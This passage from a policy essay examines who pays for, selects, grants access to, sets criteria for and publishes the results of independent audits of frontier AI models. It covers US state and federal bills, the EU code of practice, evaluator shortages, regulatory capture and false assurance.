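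Illinois took the opposite approach in July with SB 315, which from 2028 will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of these companies, but Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that designates them. If the developer hires the auditor, "financially independent" will need a precise meaning, because a ban on owning shares would still allow an auditor to earn half its income from one client. It is also uncertain what standard auditors will apply. If they only check whether a company follows its own safety framework, they will be applying a standard that the company wrote.

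Connecticut's pilot programme gives the state more control. The state can select up to five IVOs, which will assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. A company that passes can use the result as evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to take part, but also a stronger incentive to look for the most lenient IVO.

The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to undergo an assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO) every six months. The Department of Commerce would license the IVOs, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would develop the evaluation standards. The government would therefore set the criterion, instead of the developer or the evaluator. A developer could still choose among licensed IVOs unless the government assigned one.

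Dave and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols. A voluntary code of practice on how to comply calls for qualified outside evaluators, but the developer appoints them and writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which the EU's AI Office can challenge. The code also calls for appropriate access without explaining what that means in practice.

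A developer that follows the code can go without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Both exceptions seem sensible, but the developer itself makes the comparison and runs the search.

Developers also try to influence the criterion before it becomes law. OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) partly to inform emerging standards. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes its members' practices and recommends outside assessments "where appropriate". Developers know a great deal about testing models, so standards written without them could be impractical, but it is a problem when they also decide where a standard applies.

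According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has proposed a bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator can test whether a model helps to plan such an attack but would have great difficulty proving that an attack was imminent, so the word "imminent" could matter more than the threshold for deaths or damage.

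Public institutes are another source of standards. UK AISI (2026) reports that an international network of government institutes has completed its first guidance on best practice for outside evaluators. These institutes don't sell models, but they too need the companies' cooperation to test anything before release.

### Are there enough evaluators?

All these arrangements need qualified people. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of them is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of AI companies and their contractors. Many evaluators share the developers' social circles and ideas about risk, so they may overlook the same dangers. Rules on shareholdings and cooling-off periods also exclude some of the people who know the systems best.

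The shortage is more serious for some proposals than for others. Suppose the FRONTIER AI Act covered five developers and each was assessed twice a year. If each assessment took a team of six people four months, as Apollo's will at OpenAI, the assessments would take 20 person-years annually. That is a lot for a young profession, but not obviously impossible. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluations of high-risk uses in schools, companies and public services. A thousand of those, at two person-months each, would take another 167 person-years.

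They propose training, professional certificates and grants for new evaluators, and would let several small organisations combine their expertise. Designating an IVO only for specific kinds of work would also help, since someone who evaluates a tutoring program doesn't need to be an expert in cyberattacks. These measures should eventually increase the number of evaluators, but won't provide many experienced ones by 2028.

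### Will the rules go out of date?

A second objection is that a law may fix the criterion before anyone knows how to measure the danger. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect. An official test that measures the wrong thing can be worse than an informal one, because companies must keep preparing for it and regulators may be reluctant to abandon it.

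Models also change faster than most rules. Kalkar and colleagues say a leading laboratory releases a model about every two months on average, and they propose applying each finding only to the version the IVO tested. An annual audit of one version would then cover only about one release in six. If regulators revised their standards every two years, a laboratory would release about 12 models between revisions.

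Kalkar and colleagues reply that the law should introduce requirements in stages, as researchers validate the methods. Evaluators would have to disclose when no reliable method exists. Brundage and colleagues would let findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and would review a company again after a major release or incident. They would also examine matters that change more slowly, such as security and decision-making, where an annual audit makes more sense.

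These replies work best if the law fixes the evaluator's powers and leaves the tests open to revision. A passing score on a particular benchmark can become obsolete within months, whereas a right to interview staff remains useful when a new model arrives. But a flexible rule gives influence to whoever revises it, so it matters more who controls the standards body.

### Can the public body stay independent?

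A government that controls the criterion could favour its own country's companies, reward political supporters, or direct evaluators toward whichever risks concern its voters. Under a bill in Ohio, the state's attorney general, an elected official, would license the IVOs. In Washington, the Department of Commerce, whose job includes promoting American business, would license them.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a nonprofit, somewhat protected from political changes and government limits on salaries, could designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). Separate bodies would write the standards, test the models and handle disputes. Dividing the work makes it harder for one captured body to decide everything, but it also creates more organisations that need funding and must hire from the same small group of experts.

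The PCAOB was designed to resist the accounting industry's influence, but the accounting firm KPMG still got around it. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. In 2019 it agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges that included its use of this information. The inspections were like a holdout set, since firms were not supposed to know in advance which audits would be checked. An AI evaluator with secret test items would face the same danger whenever an employee left for a developer.

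### Can an audit make people less safe?

Even an honest audit can do harm if people trust it too much. Kalkar and colleagues cite an essay by Keller Scholl that warns of a false sense of safety. Hospitals and banks might adopt an approved AI model that they would otherwise have treated more carefully, much as investors trusted inflated credit ratings.

Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and an audit blocks the release of 60% of those and passes all the safe ones. Of every 100 models, 94 pass, including four of the ten dangerous ones, so a model that has passed still has about a 4% chance of being dangerous. If people use approved models three times as much as before, and harm rises in proportion to use, total harm goes up by 20% (4 × 3 = 12, compared with 10 before). The audit reduces harm only if use stays below 2.5 times its earlier level.

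Supporters can answer that clear reports would limit this effect. Kalkar and colleagues want every public statement to include the audit's limits, and they treat findings as evidence for regulators and courts instead of a final verdict. Assurance levels serve a similar purpose. But many customers will look only at whether a model passed, and Connecticut's law rewards companies for passing.

The objection is therefore strong against certificates that give companies legal protection or a marketing advantage. It is much weaker against audits that mainly produce a list of faults the company must fix, since these lower the danger without inviting as much extra trust. Doing without outside audits wouldn't remove the problem, because customers would then have to rely on the developer's own assurances.

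### Who would hold each point of control?

The table compares the arrangements. A dash means an arrangement has no rule on the point, or that Kalkar and colleagues' overview of the laws mentions none.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Who grants access | Who writes the criterion | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory fund (Kalkar and colleagues) | Developers, through the fund | The fund's committee | Developer, subject to binding arbitration | Standards bodies, with a test plan by the IVO | Fixed rules; the developer can respond but not suppress |
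| Voluntary fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | Developers, for as long as they agree | The fund, if its members allow it | Developer | — | — |
| AEF-1 | No pay that depends on the result | Shareholders must stand aside | Developer, to a minimum standard | Evaluator chooses the methods | Evaluator decides how to present the results |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Developer, until someone finds an alternative | Developer, on terms meant to prevent shopping | Developer, with deeper access at higher levels | Auditor | Full report to the company's board; summary or redacted version for the public |
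| Holdout set | — | — | Developer supplies the model | Evaluator keeps the questions | — |
| Publication of every score | — | — | — | — | Fixed rule |
| Criteria registered in advance | — | — | — | Whoever registers them, before seeing results | — |
| California SB 813 | — | Developer, if it wants an evaluation | — | State for IVOs; IVOs for models | — |
| Illinois SB 315 | — | No public body designates auditors | — | Law names the risks but leaves the standard unclear | — |
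| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | — | Only licensed IVOs qualify | — | CAISI | — |
| EU code of practice | — | Developer | Developer | Developer, subject to challenge by the AI Office | — |
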